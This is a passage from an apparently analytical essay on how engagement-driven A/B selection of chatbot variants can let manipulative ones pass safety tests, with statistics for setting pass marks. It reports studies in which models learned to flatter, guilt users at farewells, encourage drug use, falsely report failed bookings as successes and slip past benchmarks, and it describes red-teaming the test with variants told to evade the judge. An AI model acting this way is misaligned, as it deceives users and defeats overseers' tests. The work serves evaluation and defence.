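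In a manipulation test the lowest score wins, so the winning score tends to be too low. If 100 variants all manipulate in exactly 2% of their replies, and the company scores 1,000 replies from each, the lowest score will be about 1%. The company would report that its new release manipulates half as often as the others, but a fresh test would probably show about 2%.

If the variants really do differ, picking the lowest score is still better than picking at random. The danger is in believing the score, for example by relaxing another safeguard because the score is low. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in practice means pulling each score towards the average. If true rates vary between variants about as much as luck moves the scores, each score moves halfway, so a variant that scores 1% in a batch averaging 2% gets an estimate of 1.5%. A similar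 paper appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of its co-authors that shares its title with Smith and Winkler's paper, points out that both papers relied on hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which uses the results for the whole batch to work out how far to pull each score.

The adjustment accounts for luck, but not for kinds of manipulation the test doesn't measure. A variant that manipulates only in those ways scores as well as a sound variant every time, and averaging over more replies just makes the company more confident in the result.

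### Types of Goodhart effect

These are all cases of Goodhart's law, but they work in different ways and need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types.

In a regressional effect, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Ranking by test score and accepting the best of five tries are clear examples. Choosing by engagement is another if we count manipulation as part of the gap between how much people use a product and how much it benefits them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional effects the easiest type to beat, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. Working out the discount is harder for engagement, since the company would need to know how often large gains come from manipulation.

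An extremal effect occurs when selection leads into a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds its makers designed it for. Similarly, small gains in engagement might come mostly from better answers, and very large ones only from emotional dependence. A company that had studied only small gains would then trust engagement too much. Past data contain little sign of this effect, so *Embedded Agency* treats it as harder to anticipate.

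Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone. A causal effect occurs when someone acts on the system and breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, the engineer who rewrites the chatbot's remark about loneliness changes the test score but not the manipulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

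An adversarial effect requires a second party with different goals. In a company, that party might be a growth team whose bonuses depend on daily users and which knows what the safety team's test measures. The team can select for engagement among variants it expects to pass, without editing any of them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A company that rewarded engineers for every variant that passed the manipulation test would be offering a similar bounty.

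Different types of failure can produce similar symptoms. A variant that scores 1% on the test but manipulates in 5% of real conversations may have scored low by chance, its engineers may have changed it to get past the test, or it may manipulate in ways the test doesn't cover. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that a symptom alone does not identify the type, and that each type needs evidence of its own mechanism. A release process therefore needs to keep a history of each variant: how many other variants were made alongside it, how often it was tested, and what changed after each failure.

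### Where the extreme gains come from

The calculation for the most engaging passer used normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. If gains instead follow an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, large gains are more common. The manipulative variants' head start of one unit then matters equally at high and low bars, and their share is 7.0% at every bar above zero. If the distributions are normal but manipulative variants' gains vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5, their share is 24% at a bar of two units and 65% at three. The outcome at high bars therefore depends on whether the largest gains come mostly from manipulation or from ordinary improvements.

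*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a more general version of this result. It treats the measure as the sum of the true goal and an independent discrepancy. For a release process, the measure could be engagement, the goal benefit to users, and the discrepancy everything else that makes people use the product. If both parts follow normal distributions, the measure stays useful under very strong selection. By the paper's rough formula, a company could safely select the top 2 in 100 billion if the correlation between measure and goal were 0.99. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, the same correlation may justify being no more selective than taking the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

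A company might be able to report a correlation, but it is unlikely to know the shape of the tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar pair of results for choosing anything that scores above a threshold. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a much lighter one, the expected true value eventually falls back to the average it would have without selection. They also looked at reward models, which score replies during training, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly encouraging for training, but an engagement metric is a different kind of measure and may have a different tail.

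Both proofs assume that error and value are independent, and manipulation would often break that assumption by raising engagement while harming the user. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop it. For normal distributions, let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between them. At high values of the measure, the expected goal is approximately

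(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

times the threshold. If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, this fraction is always positive and strong selection still does good, a result they call benign. But now let benefit to users vary less than everything else that drives engagement, with a = 1 and b = 4, and let the two be strongly opposed, with c = −1.5. The fraction becomes −0.25. Each extra unit of engagement in the winner then comes with a quarter of a unit less benefit, without any heavy tails at all.

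Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot know in advance where this kind of breakdown begins, because nobody can write down the true goal precisely enough to measure the gap. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The premise seems right for a release process too, but the conclusion is less pressing there because a company can stop after each round, examine the winner by other means, and learn something about how often its most engaging variants are manipulative. It could also limit how many variants it compares by engagement.

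### How strong the selection is

Some people who worry about A/B tests of chatbots think the tests have been too weak to shape the models much so far. They argue that a decision to accept or reject an update supplies at most one bit of information. They expect the tests to have more influence as companies run more of them.

When a company picks the best of N variants, researchers usually measure the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which indicates how far the distribution of winners departs from the distribution of ordinary variants. The standard formula is

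ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, or 5.2 bits after dividing by ln 2. For N = 1,000 it is 8.5 bits. Once N is large, doubling the number of variants adds only about one bit.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, not its exact value. The limit is close to the true value when the same outcome rarely turns up twice. In the paper's simplest example, which has two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds one bit, however many samples are taken. If a company's 100 variants were copies of four equally common prompts, picking the best would supply at most two bits.

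Even a weak optimizer such as A/B testing can favour a trait that some variants already have. When the company chose the most engaging passer out of 100, the chance of a manipulative release rose from 2.7% to 17.8%. For manipulation alone, that is a change of less than 0.3 bits. Nearly all of the selection acted on ordinary differences in gain, but the small remainder multiplied the risk by more than six. An A/B test needs far less information than training because it selects among existing behaviours instead of creating them.

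Many companies test a single update against the current product, which is the one-bit case. Suppose a company accepts every update that passes the manipulation test and has an engagement gain above zero. Of the accepted updates, 4.5% are manipulative, compared with 2.7% of all updates that pass the test. After 50 accepted updates, all of which stay in the product, the chance that at least one is manipulative is 90%. It would still be 75% if the company ignored engagement and accepted 50 passing updates at random. With selection this weak, most of the risk comes from releasing so many imperfectly tested updates. The argument that A/B tests have done little so far could therefore be correct even for a product that has become manipulative.

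### When the effect disappears

If manipulation has no effect on engagement, Q(t − 1) in the formula becomes Q(t), the Q(t) terms cancel, and the manipulative share is 2.7% at every bar. The most engaging of a million variants that passed the test is then no more likely to be manipulative than one drawn from them at random. If users dislike manipulation, choosing by engagement lowers the manipulative share. For example, if manipulation reduces a variant's gain by half a unit, the share at a two-unit bar falls to about 0.8%. Defenders of A/B tests who expect manipulated users to leave are in effect assuming this case, but the users would have to leave before the test ended.

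The effect also disappears if there are no false passes, because selection cannot release a variant that the gate has removed. It persists, however, when the false-pass rate is very low. If the gate passes 1% of manipulative variants instead of 10%, only 0.3% of all passing variants are manipulative, but the share is still 4.5% among those with gains above three units.

These two exceptions do not protect equally well against the other ways a manipulative variant can get through. When engagement is unrelated to manipulation, retries and rewritten prompts still produce false passes, and the company releases the falsely passed variants at the rate they occur. If the test catches every manipulative variant on every try, it blocks all of these routes, but a fixed test cannot do that for kinds of manipulation it does not measure.

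## Choosing what the manipulation test measures

A manipulation test consists of situations to put a variant in and a rule for deciding which of its responses count as manipulative. The test misses a tactic if none of the situations brings it out or if the rule doesn't count it as manipulative.

A company designing such a test has to choose between single prompts and whole conversations, between real and simulated users, and between human and automated scoring. It also has to decide whether to measure propensity, efficacy or both. A team with 40 variants to test each month will lean towards single prompts, simulated users and automated counts of tactics because these are quick and cheap, but each of them misses some manipulation.

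### Single prompts and whole conversations

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 14 language models 660 separate prompts and collected one reply to each prompt. They wrote the first prompts by hand to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, then had language models write more in the same style. Three of the tested models also judged all the replies.

One of the six categories, user retention, counts replies in which the chatbot tries to foster a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what it is. It does not measure whether users stay. On average, the models tried to foster a friendship in 77% of replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. The prompts were meant to invite such replies, so ordinary users would probably see them less often. A variant that never claimed to be a friend, but ended each reply with a teasing hint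 of more to come, could still have a low rate.

A model's score in one category is a poor guide to its score in another. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest sycophancy score of the 14 models, 1%, but its user-retention score was 84%. A company that responded to the GPT-4o update by testing only for sycophancy would have ranked Claude 3 Opus as the safest model.

Kran and colleagues do not claim that DarkBench has full coverage. They derived its categories mainly from the incentives of a chatbot sold by subscription, and they mention nagging and "confirmshaming" (wording a refusal so that the user feels foolish for choosing it) as patterns that other products might show. They also could not test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots. A company can and should test its own, because the system prompt is often the only difference between two variants. They suggest fine-tuning models against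 DarkBench to remove the patterns. This may be worth doing, but a company that does it needs a different test for its release gate.

Single-prompt tests miss tactics that appear only at certain points in a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell, 200 times for each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies used one.

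A test that sampled replies evenly from ordinary use would barely detect this. In the same study, only 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish contained a farewell. Suppose a variant gives 20 replies per conversation and manipulates at every farewell but never otherwise. About 0.6% of its replies are then manipulative (0.115/20), far below the invented company's 2% pass mark. On a test made up only of farewells, all of its replies would be manipulative. A company should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of situation, with a pass mark for each, because an overall average can hide a variant that always manipulates where doing so is profitable.

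Other manipulation may appear only after hours of talk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chat logs from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who would talk for hours anyway may be more likely to end up in a romance. They still suggest that testers should look far into long conversations, which a test of five exchanges would not do.

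Long tests take a lot of computation, since the model has to process the whole conversation so far before each reply. A method that takes less is to store the first part of a long conversation and have each variant write only the next reply, as Khan Academy does with past conversations in which its tutor gave away the answer. But the earlier replies then come from another variant, so the test shows what the new variant does once a user is infatuated, not whether it would have led the user to become infatuated.

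The user's mood also matters. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context makes sycophancy worse, using Reddit posts in which people defend unpopular opinions or ask strangers to judge their conduct. A test whose imaginary users are all calm will therefore tend to underestimate sycophancy. A company can easily fix this by writing each item twice, once in a neutral tone and once as someone upset would put it.

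### Counting tactics and measuring effects

The most thorough comparison of propensity and efficacy so far is the Google DeepMind study of March 2026, which provided the earlier definition of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. The 10,101 participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to split money between two funds. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question for at least five exchanges with the model, which secretly argued for one side.

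The model had one of two sets of instructions. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate, and instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of their payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. (The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.)

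To measure propensity, the researchers used a language model to check the replies for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. They did this only for public policy, the one domain where they had checked that model's judgments against human ratings. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without.

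The difference in effect was much smaller. In public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. In finance, explicit steering more often strengthened participants' existing beliefs, but it did not reverse more beliefs or lead more people to commit money. In health, explicit steering reversed more beliefs than either the cards or the other version. In the only domain where the study measured both cue rates and effects, more than tripling the rate of cues had no detectable effect on what people believed or did, though this does not prove that the two versions had equal effects.

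This may be because some tactics fail. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour, while maligning others and casting doubt on people's surroundings were correlated with larger changes in belief. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting. But if they roughly reflect the tactics' effects, a count that treats all eight cues alike lumps together tactics that work and ones that put people off.

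The farewell study shows how much frequency and effect can differ. In a separate experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative farewells copied from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards |
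|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Leaving would hurt the chatbot | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Claim to hold the user back physically | 13.4% | 1.59 |

The two most common tactics were the weakest. The strongest was a mild remark in which the chatbot accepted the goodbye but said it had one more thing to say first. Karpas (2026), who interviewed De Freitas for the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, explains that people often recognise guilt and coercion as pressure and become wary.

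Suppose that the invented company tests its variants on farewells and fails any that manipulate in more than 15% of them. Variant A suggests in 30% of farewells that the user is leaving too soon. On the figures above, this adds an average of 0.30 × (0.98 − 0.23) = 0.23 messages per farewell. Variant B hints at something more to say in only 10% of farewells, which adds 0.10 × (3.60 − 0.23) = 0.34 messages. A fails the test and B passes, although B adds about 50% more messages per farewell.

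It would also be easy to leave the hint out of the scoring rule. Neither the hint nor flattery clearly matches any of the eight cues in the DeepMind study. Akbulut and colleagues worked with experts to choose the cues they saw as the most important threats to people's ability to make up their own minds. The list seems reasonable for a discussion of public policy, but the researchers name mental health, companionship and romance among the contexts they did not study, so a company that sells a companion chatbot would need a different list.

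A test of efficacy that counts changed minds will include those changed by good evidence, so it needs a comparison with an honest version of the same response. In the experiment on goodbyes, the plain farewell served this purpose. The test also has to run where the product will be sold, because results can differ between countries. In 22 of 24 comparisons, Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in how often they changed their beliefs or acted, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 14.

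### Real users, simulated users and judges

De Freitas and colleagues paid each participant $3 and aimed for about 200 people per condition. A similar test would cost about $600 per variant in basic payments, or $24,000 for all 40 of the invented company's variants and $6,000 for the ten that reach the A/B test. A sensible compromise is to count tactics in every variant and measure effects only in those that could still be released.

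Simulated users are much cheaper and never tire, but they may not behave like customers. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the rate of manipulative cues rose under both kinds of steering, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A pass mark based on simulated conversations may therefore be wrong for real ones. But a company cannot ethically expose people in crisis to a variant to find out whether it will exploit them, so for the most vulnerable users, a simulation is often the only test available before release.

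Scoring raises a similar trade-off. Human coders can agree closely when the task is narrow. The two who sorted the farewells reached an agreement of at least 0.91 for every app, where 1 is perfect. But at a minute per reply, reading 1,000 replies from each of 40 variants would take 667 hours, so most companies will use a language model as the judge and have people check a sample.

That check has to cover every kind of item. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 human ratings, plus some from experts, to validate their judge on 499 replies, and even then relied on it only in public policy. The choice of judge also matters. In *DarkBench*, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. A company that judges its variants with its own model risks similar leniency, which it can reduce by adding a judge from another developer.

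### Which published tests can stop a release

Developers now publish some results of this kind in system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro includes results from Akbulut and colleagues' method.

A test is a release gate only if a bad enough score would block the release, and neither the DeepMind study nor *DarkBench* proposes a pass mark. OpenAI's newer tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance come closer, since the company promised in May 2025 to treat personality problems as possible grounds for stopping a launch. But the promise did not mention emotional reliance by name, and "possible" leaves the company free to release a model with a bad score. Someone using a system card to judge a release process can therefore look for the score that would have blocked the release. If the card gives none, the test may still inform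 the company's decisions, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever changed a decision.

Tests for emotional reliance may also start too late. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that attachment is a predictable result of making a system warm, responsive and engaging, and that users began to rely on the chatbot well before any acute distress. They turned to it over ordinary discomfort, or to go over a conversation with a therapist or partner. A test that covers only people in crisis would miss this earlier stage, when a variant's worst behavior might be that it is always available and never suggests calling a friend.

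### Evidence that optimizing for engagement produces manipulation

The calculations in the previous section assumed that manipulation raises engagement. The experiment on farewells supports this for the moment when a user says goodbye, since all five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. It also suggests that they didn't stay for pleasure, because enjoyment explained none of the effect. Anger explained part of it for all five tactics, and curiosity explained part of it for the hint. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the user said again that they wanted to leave. An engagement metric would count those messages as use of the product.

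The experiment can't show whether people would have come back the next day. In a later study by the same researchers, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it, which supports the view that manipulation drives users away. Needy and coercive farewells had the strongest effects. If people act on these intentions, choosing variants by return rate may remove crude tactics but keep hints like "one more thing".

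The researchers did no training or selection, and the audit doesn't show why the apps behaved as they did. Designers may have written the tactics in, the models may have learned them from fiction, or users may have given the tactics to some of the characters they created.

Training experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now well outdated model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model played a therapist, and some users approved when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as to take drugs. In another it booked travel with a tool that failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model almost always behaved acceptably at first, but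 within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

The model also learned whom to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model gave it to them and treated the rest properly. A variant that manipulated those 2% in every reply, and nobody else, would have an overall rate of 2% and would pass the invented company's test.

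Williams and colleagues then ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. Even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies, the scores often did not change. When only 2% of them had, the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so anyone who relied on the benchmarks would have thought it had worked.

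A language model that screened the training data for harmful conversations did better in some settings. In the booking task, screening stopped the trained model from lying about success, but the model then began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judges readily recognised encouragement of drug use but often missed this subtler steering, much as a release test can miss some kinds of manipulation.

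The study's main weakness is that the researchers built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they themselves call this unrealistic in one setting. They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to be like that. This seems a fair argument that the risk exists, but it doesn't establish how often real users' ratings would teach a model to manipulate.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trained models, but included selection as a step in the training. Two small models each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people picked their favourite from each pair, and the researchers trained each model on its winners. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Another model then checked the output for false claims about products, disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement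 of unsafe behaviour. These only partly overlap with manipulation, since populist rhetoric need not deceive anyone.

Harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest increase came from Qwen3-8B on social media. After training with both preferences and comments, it beat its earlier version in 57.5% of comparisons, while the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, which became more popular while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. So the behavior an audience rewards depends partly on how the model behaved before training.

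Most of the other changes were small in absolute terms, so a test with a fixed pass mark could miss them. With the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from 0.9% to 1.4%, so it would have met a 2% pass mark before and after training. The abstract sets a 6.3% rise in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% rise in sales increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. Real people confirmed part of the gain in sales, preferring the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

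The best public evidence about selection without retraining the chatbot comes from Chai, one of the companion apps in the farewell audit. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot write four replies to each message. A second, smaller model, trained on records of users' behaviour, predicted which reply would make the user continue without asking for a different one, and the app showed that reply. In A/B tests with at least 10,000 new users per group, this raised 30-day retention by 30%. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about a further 14%.

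This is selection among individual replies rather than whole variants, but *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's models, compares whole chat systems by how much time users spend with them. Neither paper measured manipulation. The gains could have come from better stories, from hints and guilt, or from both. In the 2025 audit, five apps manipulated users who said goodbye, and Chai did so in the fewest farewells. This is slight evidence against a simple link between selecting for engagement and manipulating users, but the audit came two years after the first paper and looked at only one moment in the conversation.

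These studies show that some manipulative tactics raise engagement, that training on approval can produce manipulation in simulations, and that selection raises engagement in live products. But none of them compared the rate of manipulation before and after a company chose among variants by engagement. As in the GPT-4o case, that comparison would also require scores for the rejected variants.

### Checking the test for blind spots

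Before running the test, the company can look for blind spots by listing every way a variant could raise each engagement metric that helps decide a release. The list should include honest ways, since otherwise any gain will look suspicious. Chai's researchers found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so a faster variant may win even if what it tells people stays the same. The team then matches each dishonest way to a test item that would catch it, and any left unmatched are blind spots.

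Published taxonomies help to fill the list. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) provides one for chatbots. According to Karpas, it ranges from emotional manipulation to data extraction and coercive ways of charging money. For a chat assistant judged by return rate and session length, the list might begin as follows.

| How a variant could raise engagement | Item that would bring it out | What to count |
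|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement | A bad plan, presented once calmly and once in distress | Praise or agreement that the facts don't support |
| Guilt or pressure at the end of a chat | A farewell after several exchanges | Any attempt to delay the user |
| Withheld information | A simple question, and a farewell | Hints at something the reply could have included |
| Claims of love or sentience | The next reply in a stored, months-long conversation | Claims to feelings or needs |
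| Replacing other support | A user who mentions a friend or therapist | Discouragement, or repeated failure to encourage contact |
| Hiding failures | A task in which a tool returns an error | False reports, and attempts to talk the user out of the task |
| Targeting vulnerable users | The same request from users with different histories | Differences between the replies |

Some entries cannot be checked by testing the model's replies. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) includes a complaint about an app that reminded users of "the love that we shared" when they tried to delete their accounts. That text is part of the deletion screen, so a test of replies would miss it, as it would miss notifications. A person has to review these parts of the product whenever a variant changes them.

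The team should try each item on a variant that is known to manipulate, because an item can look suitable and still catch nothing. For each row of the table, an engineer can write a system prompt telling the model to use that tactic, then run it through the whole test, including the judge and the pass mark. If the planted variant passes, a single run has shown that the test can miss that tactic. If the variant fails, the result is less conclusive, because a model told to manipulate will often do so more crudely than one chosen through several rounds of selection. The engineer should then tell the model to use the tactic rarely, only with lonely users, or without any of the phrases that the judge flagged, and run the test again.

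## Counting the variants and setting the pass mark

Even a test with no blind spots will sometimes pass a manipulative variant by luck, because the test covers only a sample of situations and the variant may happen to reply without manipulation in most of them. More test items make this unlikely for any one variant, but the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with the number a company tries. A pass mark that is strict enough for one variant can therefore be far too lenient for fifty.

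*StepCOPS* (2026) describes the same difficulty for teams that choose among trained models, system prompts and settings. A guarantee calculated for one candidate may not hold for the winner if the team used the same data to pick that winner.

### The gate as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands unless the data give strong evidence against it. For a release gate, the null hypothesis should be "this variant is manipulative". A variant then passes only if there is strong evidence that it is not manipulative, and the test limits the chance of a false pass. If the null hypothesis were "this variant is sound", a company could pass almost anything by running a test too small to find evidence of manipulation.

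*Learn then Test* (2021) set out this arrangement for choosing the settings of a machine-learning system. The null hypothesis for each candidate setting is that its risk is above a limit, and rejecting it certifies the setting. For a manipulation test, the limit is the true rate of manipulation at which the company considers a variant manipulative. The pass mark applies to the measured rate and has to be lower than the limit, because a variant can score below its true rate by chance.

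Suppose the limit is 10% of replies. A variant answers 200 items once each and passes with at most 12 failures, meaning replies that the judge classes as manipulative. A variant exactly at the limit will have 20 failures on average. Its chance of having 12 or fewer is

Σ C(200, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to 12, ≈ 0.032.

Worse variants pass less often, so no variant at or above the limit has more than a 3.2% chance of passing. The same sum gives the p-value of a variant with 12 failures, the chance that a variant at the limit would have 12 or fewer.

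If the company tests 50 variants, all of them at the limit, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.968⁵⁰, or 80%. If only 10 were at the limit and the rest were sound, the chance would be 28%. But the company doesn't know how many are manipulative, so it should plan for the worst case of 80%.

To keep the chance of any false pass under 5%, the company can allow each of the 50 variants a 0.1% chance of a false pass (0.05/50). A variant at the limit has a 0.14% chance of 8 or fewer failures, which is too high, and a 0.05% chance of 7 or fewer. The pass mark therefore drops from 12 failures to 7.

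The stricter pass mark also stops some sound variants. A variant with a true rate of 3% would pass 99% of the time with the old pass mark but only 75% of the time with the new one. The remedy is a longer test. By the normal approximation, the number of items that gives such a variant a 95% chance is

n ≈ [(3.09 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.10 − 0.03)]² ≈ 298.

A standard normal variable exceeds 3.09 with probability 0.1% and 1.645 with probability 5%. An exact calculation agrees closely. With 300 items and a pass mark of 14 failures, a variant at the limit passes 0.06% of the time and a variant with a 3% failure rate passes 96% of the time.

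The same formula shows how the test has to grow with the number of variants.

| Variants tried | Chance of a false pass allowed for each | Items needed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 120 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 600 | 0.008% | 410 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005% | 530 |

Going from 50 variants to 10,000 less than doubles the length of the test, so a company gains little by leaving variants out of the count. Having variants close to the limit lengthens the test much more. If the sound variants had a true rate of 6% instead of 3%, a batch of 50 would need about 1,100 items.

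Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that the exact binomial sum is usually much sharper for pass-or-fail items than Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that works for any score between 0 and 1. For a variant with 7 failures out of 200, the exact p-value is 0.0005, but Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2 × 200 × 0.065²), or about 0.18. A team that used Hoeffding's inequality here would wrongly conclude that its test was far too short. The inequality is still useful for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of how manipulative each reply is.

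### What counts as a try

The correction should include every variant that was tested for manipulation. The company with 40 variants, ten of which reach the A/B test, should count 40, because each of the 40 was an opportunity for a manipulative variant to pass by chance. Variants that the engineers dropped before the manipulation test needn't be counted.

| What the company did | How to count it |
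|---|---|
| Tested a variant and later abandoned it | One try |
| Ran a failed variant again | Another try, unless the pass mark applies to the pooled results |
| Edited a failed variant and resubmitted it | A new variant, with a note of the results its engineers had seen |
| Gave separate verdicts for different groups of users | One try per group, if a variant may go to any group where it passes |
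| Tried several judges, scoring thresholds or pass marks | One try for each that could have decided the outcome |
| Had a program write and screen variants | One try for every variant the program scored on the test |

The count should include retests of an unchanged product. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing model evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

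Dividing users into groups can also multiply the tries. Suppose the company tests 50 variants separately for four age groups and releases each variant to any group where it passes. That makes 200 tries, so each gets 0.025%, and the pass mark on a 200-item test falls to 6 failures.

Choices about the test itself also count. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses data to choose the cheapest deployable version of a model, so it divides its allowance for error among the versions as well as the thresholds it considers. With only two versions, this had little effect. Together with two other corrections, it changed the main results by a median of 1.0 percentage point and at most 8.2.

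Programs can generate many variants quickly. If a loop like the one in *SAGE* completed 180 rounds a year and wrote five prompts each time, it would produce 900 variants. It might also test hundreds more and discard them before a person saw them, so the logging has to happen inside the loop.

Dividing the 5% by the number of variants works however similar the variants are, but it assumes that nobody used the test's earlier results to write them. When engineers revise variants in response to failures, adding the new versions to the count isn't enough, because the count can still understate the risk, which is a problem for held-out sets.

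### Similar variants count for less

Fifty variants that share most of their system prompt tend to pass or fail together, so the risk of at least one false pass by chance is lower than with fifty unrelated variants. The effective number of variants is the number of independent variants that would carry the same risk.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated a related problem in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and compared every pair at the usual 5% level. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one false difference 26.5% of the time. The simulated comparisons did so only 19.2% of the time because they shared models, which is about the same risk as four independent comparisons. This was still nearly four times the intended 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold for each comparison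 by six reduced the overall risk to 4.2%.

How much similarity between variants reduces the risk depends on what makes their scores vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, distinguishes two sources of variation in a score, the choice of items and the randomness of a model's reply to a given item. Two nearly identical variants tested on the same items share the variation from item choice but not the variation from random replies.

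In one of Miller's examples, the choice of items accounts for a third of the variation. If that were true of the manipulation test, the scores of near-copies would have a correlation of about one-third. With the original pass mark of 12 failures, the chance of at least one false pass among 50 near-copies at the limit would then be about 48% instead of 80%, and the 50 would count as about 20 independent variants. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be about 12%, and they would count as about 4.

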